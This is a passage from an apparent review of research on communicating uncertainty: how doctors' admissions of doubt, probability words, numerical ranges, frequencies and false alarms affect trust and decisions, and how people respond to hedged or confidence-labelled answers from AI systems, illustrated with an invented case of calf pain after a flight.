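The averages combine opposite reactions. Some participants felt reassured to hear the doctor name the frightening causes and explain why they were unlikely. They said they would otherwise have gone home wondering about cancer, or looked it up. Others found the same explanation frightening, and one complained that the doctor "flip-flopped" between saying that nothing was wrong and that something might be. Two-thirds of the participants were over 50 and three-quarters had a degree, so the balance of reactions could differ among other patients.

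### Evidence from real consultations

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care and Its Impact on Patient Experience* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 studies of how family doctors and other generalists talk about uncertainty. Some researchers recorded consultations and others surveyed or interviewed the people involved. Explicit statements such as "I don't know" had mixed effects.

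In a survey of 550 British patients and 66 of their doctors, patients had less confidence in a doctor who expressed uncertainty, and they viewed such statements more negatively than the doctors did. They did not mind a doctor looking something up in a book or on a computer, but asking a nurse damaged their confidence. A larger American study, with 100 doctors and 4,746 patients, found no link between explicit doubt and patients' ratings of their doctors. In Switzerland, expressed doubt was associated with lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman and the patient a man. The harm from admitting doubt can evidently depend on who is speaking, and changing the wording will not remove that difference.

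In recordings of 43 consultations at an American veterans' clinic, patients were more satisfied with doctors who openly admitted doubt, but only if the doctors also gave information, spoke positively and treated the patient as a partner. Dahm and colleagues recommend combining these habits with an explanation of the doctor's reasoning. Their advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. All 43 patients were men, and those whose doctors expressed doubt also wanted more information and got more of it, so their interest may account for some of the satisfaction. The claim that honesty and a plan build trust is based partly on interviews with 18 children's doctors and other clinicians about how families react, and the families might have described their reactions differently.

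Admitting doubt may also encourage patients to share more, a benefit that ratings of the doctor do not measure. In recorded consultations, patients tended to say more after a doctor expressed doubt, though the association was weak. Patients were more ready to offer their own view when the doctor phrased the diagnosis as a tentative question than when the doctor simply proposed one. A doctor may learn relevant facts this way, such as a recent flight or a new medicine, and that could be worth seeming slightly less competent.

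None of the 19 studies measured how patients felt about their care when the doctor did not mention uncertainty, so the mixed results do not show that leaving it unmentioned is better.

### Why "not sure" might do more harm than "60%"

One explanation is that people treat confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is reasonable when they have nothing else to go on, because people are often surer of things they know well. But it also gives advisers a reason to overstate their confidence, and Gaertig and Simmons cite research suggesting that some knowingly do so for this reason. They also cite experiments in which people preferred overconfident advisers to calibrated ones, at least when it was hard to check who had been right.

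The heuristic explains why saying "not sure" lowers an adviser's ratings, but not why giving a range or a probability doesn't. If people simply wanted certainty, they should prefer "45 points" to "between 30 and 60". They must be judging how well the adviser seems to understand the situation, and someone who can put limits on an unknown figure seems to understand it fairly well.

Reactions to uncertainty may also depend on whether the answer already exists. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a paper on how people respond to their own uncertainty, suggests that not knowing an existing fact may be more unpleasant than facing something still undecided, because it points to a gap in one's own knowledge. The same could apply to advisers. Nobody can know tomorrow's score, so a forecaster who gives a range seems to be describing how unpredictable the game is. A child's stomach pain already has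 a cause, so a doctor who says "I'm not sure" may leave the parents thinking that a better doctor would know.

One result counts against a simple version of this idea. In the survey study, the strangers had already answered the questions when the adviser made the predictions, so the adviser was uncertain about facts that already existed. Adding a range still increased reliance by about six points, one of the larger effects in the series. Perhaps people object only to ignorance of things an adviser ought to know, and nobody expects an adviser to know how many of 100 strangers prefer vanilla ice cream. Researchers could test this by keeping the adviser's words the same and varying whether a competent adviser would have known the answer.

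A third explanation is that people who stop to think about whether certainty is possible will distrust an adviser who claims it. This would fit the results of side-by-side comparisons, since seeing two advisers disagree about how much is known gives people a reason to reflect. In the sports studies, participants chose the adviser who gave uncertain advice. In the video study, most people preferred the doubtful doctor, even though their separate ratings of trust barely differed. But none of these experiments measured reflection directly, and little evidence shows which people are more reflective. Education did not predict people's preferences in the video study. The clinicians interviewed about families thought that more educated parents asked for more details but were less comfortable with doubt.

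These accounts lead to different advice. If people mostly respond to how confident an adviser sounds, the adviser need only change "I'm not sure, but I think it's a strain" to "This is most likely a strain." If they object to ignorance that seems avoidable, the adviser should also explain why nobody could know yet, for example that a strain and a clot can feel alike and it takes a scan to tell them apart. Experiments on human advisers don't test whether a first-person hedge does similar damage when an AI system writes it.

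### From ratings to decisions

Parents who read about an invented child can say they would follow the doctor's instructions without having to take a day off work to do it. Participants in the video study could not ask questions, because the doctor spoke to a camera. In a real consultation, a patient alarmed by the word "cancer" can ask how likely it is, and the answer may remove much of the worry. The video study may therefore exaggerate the worry that doubt causes, and it does not measure what people would have learned by asking.

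Participants in the sports studies made real choices, but they earned at most 25 cents for a correct prediction. People may rely on advice differently when a mistake could put them in hospital.

Another problem is that participants rated the doctors without learning whether they were right, so a confident doctor's rating did not fall if the doctor was wrong. In their 2021 review, Cox and colleagues describe research with patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Family doctors had often given them a harmless explanation at first without discussing any alternatives. Interviewing only people with cancer cannot show how many others were spared pointless worry. But the alternative hypothesis mattered most for these patients, and many might have rated the doctor highly if asked right after the first appointment.

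### Advice to doctors on discussing an unclear diagnosis

Most doctors seem to hint at doubt more than they state it. In the earlier study by Cox and colleagues, the 36 hospital doctors often used phrases such as "the most likely diagnosis" when explaining their cases, but they rarely said outright that the diagnosis might be wrong. Few had been trained to discuss uncertainty. The experiments on ratings give some support for hinting, since "most likely" did better than "not sure". But patients can miss a hint, and some of the doctors gave none. One told the patient with a headache that a brain scan had ruled out a bleed, although a small chance of one remained.

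Published recommendations go further than most of these doctors did. In *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* (2021), Medendorp, Stiggelbout and colleagues found 11 publications that advise clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly and explain the evidence. Only three studies supplied supporting data. One found that people caring for disabled older patients preferred open discussion, and another that people receiving genetic counselling could take an active part in handling an uncertain diagnosis. The third, an experiment, found that cancer patients had a more realistic idea of how much survival times vary if someone had explicitly discussed the variation with them.

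The most detailed guide is *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, by Khazen, Mirica and colleagues (2023). They consulted 69 people, mostly patients and family doctors, and identified six elements for a conversation about an unclear diagnosis. Here are the six elements, with invented wording for the traveller with the sore calf.

1. The most likely diagnosis and the main alternatives: "This is most likely a strain, but there is a small chance of a blood clot."
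2. The next steps and what to watch for: "If the calf is swollen, warm or red, see a doctor today."
3. The expected course and how long it should take: "A strain should start to ease within a few days."
4. The limits of the examination and tests: "A clot can be present even if the calf looks normal."
5. How to get in touch again: "Ring this number if it gets worse, including at night."
6. Room for the patient's own thoughts: "Does that fit with what you've noticed?"

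The ranked answer at the start covered the first two elements. Adding the third and fourth would take a couple of sentences.

An early draft of the guide included a leaflet for patients, with a general explanation of diagnostic uncertainty on one side and information about the patient's own symptoms on the other. The researchers meant the general explanation as honesty, but some patients in the focus groups saw it as "evasive legal caveats". Their suspicion was understandable, because the text would have fitted any patient and so was in effect a disclaimer. A malpractice insurer was also paying for the project. Khazen and colleagues cut most of the general text and kept the part about the patient's own illness, which the patients liked.

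Two doctors then tried the final version of the guide with 15 patients, all of whom thought it improved their care. The doctors had no comparison group, and both had helped to design the guide. The patients in the focus groups came from advocacy organisations, and many had experienced a diagnostic error, so they may have been unusually interested in hearing about doubt. Even so, one of them wanted "answers not excuses". Hardeep Singh, the senior researcher on the stomach pain study, told The Hospitalist that the guide was "a great start". It sets out which subjects doctors should cover, but Singh thinks finding the best words for them will take more research.

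## Words, numbers and rare dangers in risk communication research

Some of the research on wording that Singh called for already exists, though most of it concerns drug leaflets, official statistics and weather forecasts rather than diagnoses. Researchers in these fields have measured what people take "unlikely" to mean and how they respond to repeated warnings about events that don't happen.

### What people take "unlikely" to mean

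An adviser who calls the traveller's clot "unlikely" has 5% in mind, but the traveller may think of a different number. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay people. The table shows the average probability people attached to some common words, and the lowest and highest individual answers where the review gives them.

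| Word | Average | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | |
| Common | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% to 100% |

Someone who puts "rare" at 80% may not have been paying attention, so the extreme answers probably exaggerate the problem. But even group averages for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%.

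Differences of this size can change decisions. If a missed clot is 10 times as bad as a needless visit, seeing a doctor is worthwhile when the chance of a clot is above 9.1%. A traveller who takes "unlikely" to mean 18% will then see a doctor, even though the 5% the adviser meant is too low to justify a visit. If a missed clot is 40 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2.4%, and a traveller who takes the word to mean 2% will stay at home when they should go.

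Official definitions of risk words do not always help. European Commission guidelines use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, but lay readers take it to mean almost 10%, which is about a hundred times too high or more. "Common" officially means 1% to 10%, but readers take it to mean about 59%. Their interpretation is understandable, since few people would call a side effect common if it happened to 2% of patients.

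Organisations also define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 60% to 90% for NATO, and 55% to 80% for American intelligence agencies. A reader who sees only the word cannot tell which range the writer meant.

Readers interpret a probability word more accurately when its numerical range is printed beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They calculated how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, an official range of 5% to 20% and an answer of 1% to 15% share 10 of the 19 points they span, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when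 the range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up box raised the overlap only to about 40%, partly because about half of the readers never opened the table or box.

This was an easy test, because readers in the bracket group could simply copy the range, and it did not show that they would make better decisions. Readers of climate reports did worse in an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, where agreement with the IPCC's scale was 27% with a linked table and only 40% with brackets. The scale may be partly responsible, since its categories overlap. A 5% chance counts as both "very unlikely" (under 10%) and "unlikely" (under 33%).

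People disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely" in the intelligence experiment. Wintle and colleagues suggest that negative words draw attention to the event not happening, which can also affect choices. In research they cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain", although another group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. People may therefore react differently to "There is some chance of a clot" and "A clot is unlikely", even when both describe a 5% risk.

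Andreadis and colleagues compared the preferences of 12 groups, and in 10 of them a majority wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Yet doctors sometimes avoid numbers because they expect patients to dislike them.

### Doubt about the number itself

The 5% is only an estimate, and an adviser may worry that people will trust it less if told so. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports experiments with figures like those in the news. In one experiment, some people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

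Across four experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. If we paired people at random, someone who saw the plain number would trust it more than someone who saw the range about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and more than someone who saw the vague sentence about 65% of the time.

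Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care, about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. The effects followed the same pattern but were smaller. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations.

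| Addition to the plain figure | Trust in the number, four experiments | Trust in the source, four experiments | Trust in the number, 12 countries | Trust in the source, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.11 | No clear change |
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not detectably reduce trust. The narrow range and the readers' existing trust in the statisticians made a loss of trust less likely. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes two trials of a public health message in which adding a margin of error to a plain-language version made the information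 seem less trustworthy in Norway, but not clearly so in the US.

These experiments compared a range, which showed how far off the figure might be, with a vague sentence that didn't, so they don't show that doubt is safe to express in numbers but not in words. Words can also be too weak to convey doubt. Calling a figure "estimated" neither reduced trust nor made readers less certain. Some loss of trust in a number is reasonable if people had assumed it was exact. An adviser has more reason to worry about losing people's trust in the source, and ranges barely affected that. On this evidence, "about 5%, and probably between 2% and 10%" is better than "about 5%, but that's uncertain".

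Kerr and colleagues also showed 2,309 British adults estimates of either current or future COVID-19 deaths. Trust was much the same for both, which is further evidence against the simple idea that people judge an adviser more harshly for not knowing an existing fact than for not knowing a future one.

An adviser can also say how good the evidence behind a number is. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021), people saw the range of temperatures forecast for the coming night and decided how to use a budget for emergency aid. They were more cautious when the range was wider and when the forecaster expressed low confidence. Similarly, "I'm not very confident in that 5%" could lead the traveller to see a doctor. That would often be an overreaction, because only the average estimate matters if the traveller has to decide at once.

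### Frequencies and comparisons

Some probability problems are much easier to solve as natural frequencies, which are counts of people in a single group. Padilla and colleagues recount a study in which researchers told gynaecologists that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammograms are 90% accurate, and that 9% of healthy women get a false positive. When asked for the chance that a patient had cancer, 79% got it wrong. After training to turn the percentages into frequencies, 87% got it right.

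The frequencies make the answer fairly easy to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women with a positive result, or about 9%, have cancer. The earlier calculation about swollen calves, in which 35 of 130 travellers with swelling had a clot, works the same way.

The benefit comes from combining several pieces of information, so changing a lone "5%" to "5 in 100" may do little. A game in which students manage a road maintenance company supports this. Each night they see a forecast temperature and either pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads freeze. Padilla and colleagues note that players who also saw the chance of frost made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. It made little difference whether the chance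 appeared as a percentage or as a number of days in 100.

Advisers can also compare one risk with another, but comparisons can mislead. "Fifty times the normal risk" might describe a rise from 0.1% to 5% or from 0.001% to 0.05%, and only a 5% risk is likely to justify seeing a doctor. Such relative figures can lead people to take precautions they do not need. Comparing the clot with a familiar danger such as driving can make people take it too lightly, because they tend to discount risks they are used to and feel they control. A comparison with a game of chance avoids both problems. A 5% chance is slightly less than the chance of tossing four heads in a row, though this comparison leaves out how bad a clot would be.

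### Small chances of frightening outcomes

Some people treat a small chance as zero, and others treat it as much larger than it is. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people in an experiment to bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the average loss. An adviser who mentions a 5% chance of a clot can expect both reactions, so wording that produces the right amount of concern on average could still be wrong for most readers.

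Fear can make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median answer for a possible $20 loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount by less than half. Fear may not be the whole explanation, since it is hard to put a price on a shock and the participants only had to imagine one.

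People do not seem to assign a higher probability to a word like "rare" when the outcome is severe. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people estimated the probability of a "rare" event at 10% when it was severe and 14% when it was mild. A frightened reader may therefore understand that a clot is unlikely and still be unable to think about anything else.

Giving people the probability can also lead them to take too few precautions. Salting the roads was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above one in six, or about 17%. Overall, players who saw the chance of frost chose better than those who saw only the temperature, but when the chance was between 17% and 23%, they did worse because they salted less often. A 20% chance probably seemed too small to bother with. Only 2 of the 155 players who saw the chance of frost said they had compared the cost of salt with the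 penalty. Players did better at these low probabilities when they saw advice as well as the number.

A 5% chance of a clot sounds small, and few travellers will work out their own threshold for acting on it. The adviser should also explain why the chance matters and what to do about it.

### Warnings that come to nothing

People who hear many warnings about dangers with a 5% chance of happening may begin to ignore the warnings, because most of those dangers will not happen. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

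In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) compared ways of communicating risk in a game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid for safety or risked losing 100 tokens. For half of the players, safety cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. That chance averaged 50%, which made taking the risk the normal choice. Players saw the probability of a loss for each round, a recommendation, or both.

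When safety was worth buying, players bought it 88% of the time if they saw only the probability, 62% if they saw only a recommendation, and 82% if they saw both. When the normal choice of taking the risk was best, they made it 86% of the time with a recommendation and 81% with a probability. Results were similar for the other players, who paid only 25 tokens for safety and for whom taking the risk was the exception.

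In every format, false alarms made players less willing to depart from the normal choice, especially when they saw only a recommendation. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained how they calculated the recommendations, and found little evidence that the explanation could replace showing the probability. People apparently want to see how close a call each decision is. But buying safety was the exceptional choice at probabilities above 75%, so the game doesn't test how people respond to repeated warnings about a 5% danger.

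LeClerc and Joslyn used a later version of the road-salting game in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). A computer advised players to salt the roads when the chance of frost passed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Its recommendations proved unnecessary between 53% and 68% of the time. Players made worse decisions at the highest and lowest false alarm rates, and reducing the rate slightly had no significant effect. Fewer false alarms also meant more frosts without a warning. Players made better decisions and were more likely to follow the advice when it included the chance of frost.

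The evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. The economists Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the US with a higher recent rate of false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern US took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the rate were unrelated to the actual rate, and those who thought it was higher were more likely to protect themselves.

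Deaths and injuries are a more reliable measure than people's accounts of what they do, but places with many false alarms may also differ in housing or storm timing. If residents do not know how often their local warnings are wrong, it is less clear how false alarms could cause the extra deaths. The cry-wolf effect is well supported in games where people see every outcome, but less certain in ordinary life.

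Stating the probability reduces the effect of false alarms but doesn't remove it. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic forecasts in games with real payments. After false alarms, they did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service. Brief lessons on probability made little difference. Even one false alarm may do damage. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for the next vehicle, though two false alarms were no worse than one.

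An adviser can at least avoid making a warning sound like a prediction. For this reason, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcanoes, suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. A traveller who is told "This could be a clot, see a doctor" may feel that the warning was wrong when the scan is clear. If the adviser says instead that 5 in 100 such people have a clot, the traveller knows beforehand that the scan will probably be clear.

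### Numeracy and practice

People differ in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In the intelligence experiment by Wintle and colleagues, more numerate readers gave ranges closer to the official ones, but the correlation was only 0.25, so a numeracy test would not reliably predict how any one reader will understand "unlikely". Andreadis and colleagues cite evidence that more numerate people are more comfortable with numbers and have a stronger preference for them. An adviser who doesn't know how numerate a reader is can use a word and a number together.

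Experts need a clear format too, as the gynaecologists' mistakes show. Wintle and colleagues also cite a study of weather forecasters, who had learned to attach particular numbers to particular words. When the context changed, the forecasters varied as much as other people in how they translated the words into numbers.

Practice may matter more than education, at least when people find out what happened. Bolton and Katok's players made better decisions over the rounds. In the original road-salting game, however, seeing the chance of frost did not improve decisions among players who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts. Someone who checks the weather every morning can learn from experience what a 20% chance of rain means, but the traveller has one sore calf and may never learn what was wrong with it. The results from these games may therefore overstate how well people use a number they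 see only once.

### Three versions of the clot warning

Here are three ways to give the traveller the same warning, again with the invented figures.

- Words: "This is most likely a strain. A blood clot is unlikely, but it can be dangerous, so see a doctor today if the calf is swollen."
- Words and numbers: "This is most likely a strain (about 85%). A blood clot is unlikely (about 5%), but it can be dangerous, so see a doctor today if the calf is swollen."
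- Frequencies: "Out of 100 people with pain like yours after a long flight, about 85 have a strain, 10 have something else harmless and 5 have a blood clot, which can be dangerous. About 13 of the 100 have a swollen calf, and 3 or 4 of those 13 have a clot. If yours is swollen, see a doctor today."

The version in words is the easiest to read, but the average reader may put the chance of a clot at about 18%, and some will put it near zero. The instruction makes this less harmful, because a traveller can check for swelling and act on it without knowing the probability. The word is a bigger problem for travellers who face a different decision, such as someone about to board another long flight who wants to know whether to get the calf checked first.

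Adding the numbers should bring readers closer to what the adviser means, as the brackets did in the intelligence reports, and most patients seem to want them. The road-salting results suggest that "5%" on its own could make some people ignore the clot, so the adviser should keep the reminder that a clot can be dangerous. This is probably the best version for a first reply.

The frequencies show why swelling matters, but also that most people with a swollen calf don't have a clot either, so a traveller whose scan is clear has less reason to dismiss the next warning. But this version contains six numbers, which is a lot for someone who is worried or bad at arithmetic. An adviser could save it for people who ask how much difference the swelling makes.

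## Experiments on AI answers that express doubt

All three versions of the clot warning commit to a leading explanation before they mention the danger. An AI system can also express doubt more loosely, by putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. Sports forecasters and doctors who talked like this got lower ratings in several of the experiments on human advisers. Researchers have since tested whether people react to an AI system the same way, and whether its hedges help them make better decisions.

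### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Participants could look things up wherever they liked. Most also saw replies from "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The researchers had collected these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and picked the questions so that exactly half of the replies were wrong.

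One group saw no AI replies, and another saw replies without hedges. The researchers added a hedge to a random half of the replies shown to the other two groups. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each reply stayed the same.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Desire to use the system (1 to 5) |
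|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% | | |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same directions, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that only the first-person wording works. The only clear difference between the two groups in the table is that people were less keen to use the system that said "I'm not sure".

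Some of the benefit probably came from people looking things up. Participants without the AI said they had used an internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among those who saw AI replies without hedges. In the first-person group, the figure was 34% when the AI's reply was hedged and 23% when it wasn't.

### How likely an error must be before a hedge helps

Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedge carried no information about whether a reply was wrong. It could still help, because the AI was wrong half the time and people who did their own research were right much more often. To see how the benefit arose, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

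| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, replies without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, replies with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the reply was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the reply was right. If q is the chance that a reply is wrong, the hedge helps on average when 8.4q is greater than 3.0(1 − q), or when q is above about 26%. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong replies but lowered it by 11.7 points on right ones, so it helps on average when q is above about 43%.

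If an AI system were right nine times in ten and hedged at random, then on these figures each first-person hedge would lower its users' accuracy by about 2 points on average, and each impersonal one by about 9. The exact thresholds are unreliable because they come from an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each kind. The thresholds also count all mistakes equally, but a hedge on "It's a strain" could be worthwhile at a much lower chance of error if the alternative is a blood clot. As with mentioning a danger, AI systems should express doubt where errors are likely or would be serious.

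The table also suggests that the two kinds of hedge work differently. Even in replies without a hedge, people in the first-person group caught more errors than people who never saw one (43.6% compared with 33.0%), but people in the impersonal group did not. First-person doubt may have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal doubt affected only the reply it came with. This would fit both the lower desire to use the first-person system and participants' explanations of the hedges. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. As with human advisers, people's reactions may depend on whether the ignorance looks like the adviser's fault.

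### Judging whether an answer is right

Hedges are more useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers, which requires the system to have some ability to detect its own errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models could assess whether their own answers were correct with how well readers could do so from the text.

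The researchers used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o for trivia. For multiple choice, they measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's written explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

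The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the differences. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

For example, suppose a reader is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 50% confident in each of another 100, of which 40 are right. The reader's confidence is too high by 20 points in the first group and 10 points in the second, for an average error of 15 points. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 36% of the time, and the two are tied 48% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives a discrimination score of 0.60.

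Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, mostly because people overestimated the models on multiple-choice questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 points on average, and those who thought they knew the subject did no better. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People may overestimate a model less when it answers more typical questions.

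In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's replies and how they expressed confidence ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while some replies contained only the answer and the expression of confidence. People had more confidence in longer replies but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long replies and 0.57 for those with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The traveller may therefore believe "You've strained your calf" more readily if a paragraph about muscle fibres follows it, even though the paragraph is no evidence against a clot.

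People responded sensibly to the wording, and had the least confidence in replies that began "I am not sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence, by going back to the second experiment and keeping only the judgements where it happened to match. In this subset, both gaps were smaller than with the models' default explanations, though people were generally still less well calibrated than the models. This is good evidence that ordinary explanations leave out information that readers could use. Testing a system that actually worded its answers this way would give stronger evidence, since people who use it for longer might learn to trust its hedges or to ignore them.

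### Doubt without an alternative

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to find a better one.

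A small experiment with Vietnamese university students also found no benefit from hesitant wording. Nguyen and Do gave the students a reading question with four options and an AI reply that argued for one of the wrong ones. Of the 49 students who saw an assertive reply, 45% answered correctly, compared with 30% of the 30 who saw a hesitant one full of words like "might" and "perhaps". Hesitant wording could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7, so the experiment does not show that it does harm, but a large improvement on this question is unlikely. Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitancy may make an AI seem humble and so more persuasive. A slightly larger share of students chose the AI's wrong answer after the hesitant reply (40% compared with 35%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

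Hedges helped with the medical questions but not with these, and one reason may be that doubt about "yes" is a reason to answer "no", while doubt about option C leaves three other options. Another possible reason is that participants could search the web for the medical questions and often did. No experiment has separated these explanations, but both suggest that doubt is more useful when people have a clear alternative or a way to check the answer. "I'm not sure it's a strain" resembles the four-option case because it doesn't tell the traveller what else might be wrong. Adding "it could be a blood clot, so check whether the calf is swollen" gives the traveller an alternative and a way to test it. Experiments that show users several answers can test more directly whether supplying alternatives helps.

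### What people take "85% confident" to mean

A designer can also show doubt outside the answer, as a label or a percentage underneath. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied such indicators through interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were Americans who used AI.

The people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". But they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

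These readings would lead the traveller to act differently. If "85% confident" means an 85% chance of a strain, it makes sense to ask what else it could be. If it means 85% of the reply is accurate, the diagnosis might be certain and only the advice about rest in doubt. If it means the system has checked, there is nothing left to do. An adviser can avoid the problem by attaching the number to a specific claim, as in "about 85% of people with pain like yours have a strain".

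In the survey, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one question and reply about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The reply was either right or wrong. It appeared alone or with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, a set of source icons, or source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

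High-confidence indicators raised accuracy ratings only slightly, to 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for low-confidence ones. Correct replies averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a similarly small difference. One wrong reply recommended starting the drug at five times the correct dose. It ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional as the correct reply, so this disclaimer could not help anyone tell them apart. Similarly, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept wrong answers uncritically even though the major platforms warn everyone to double-check.

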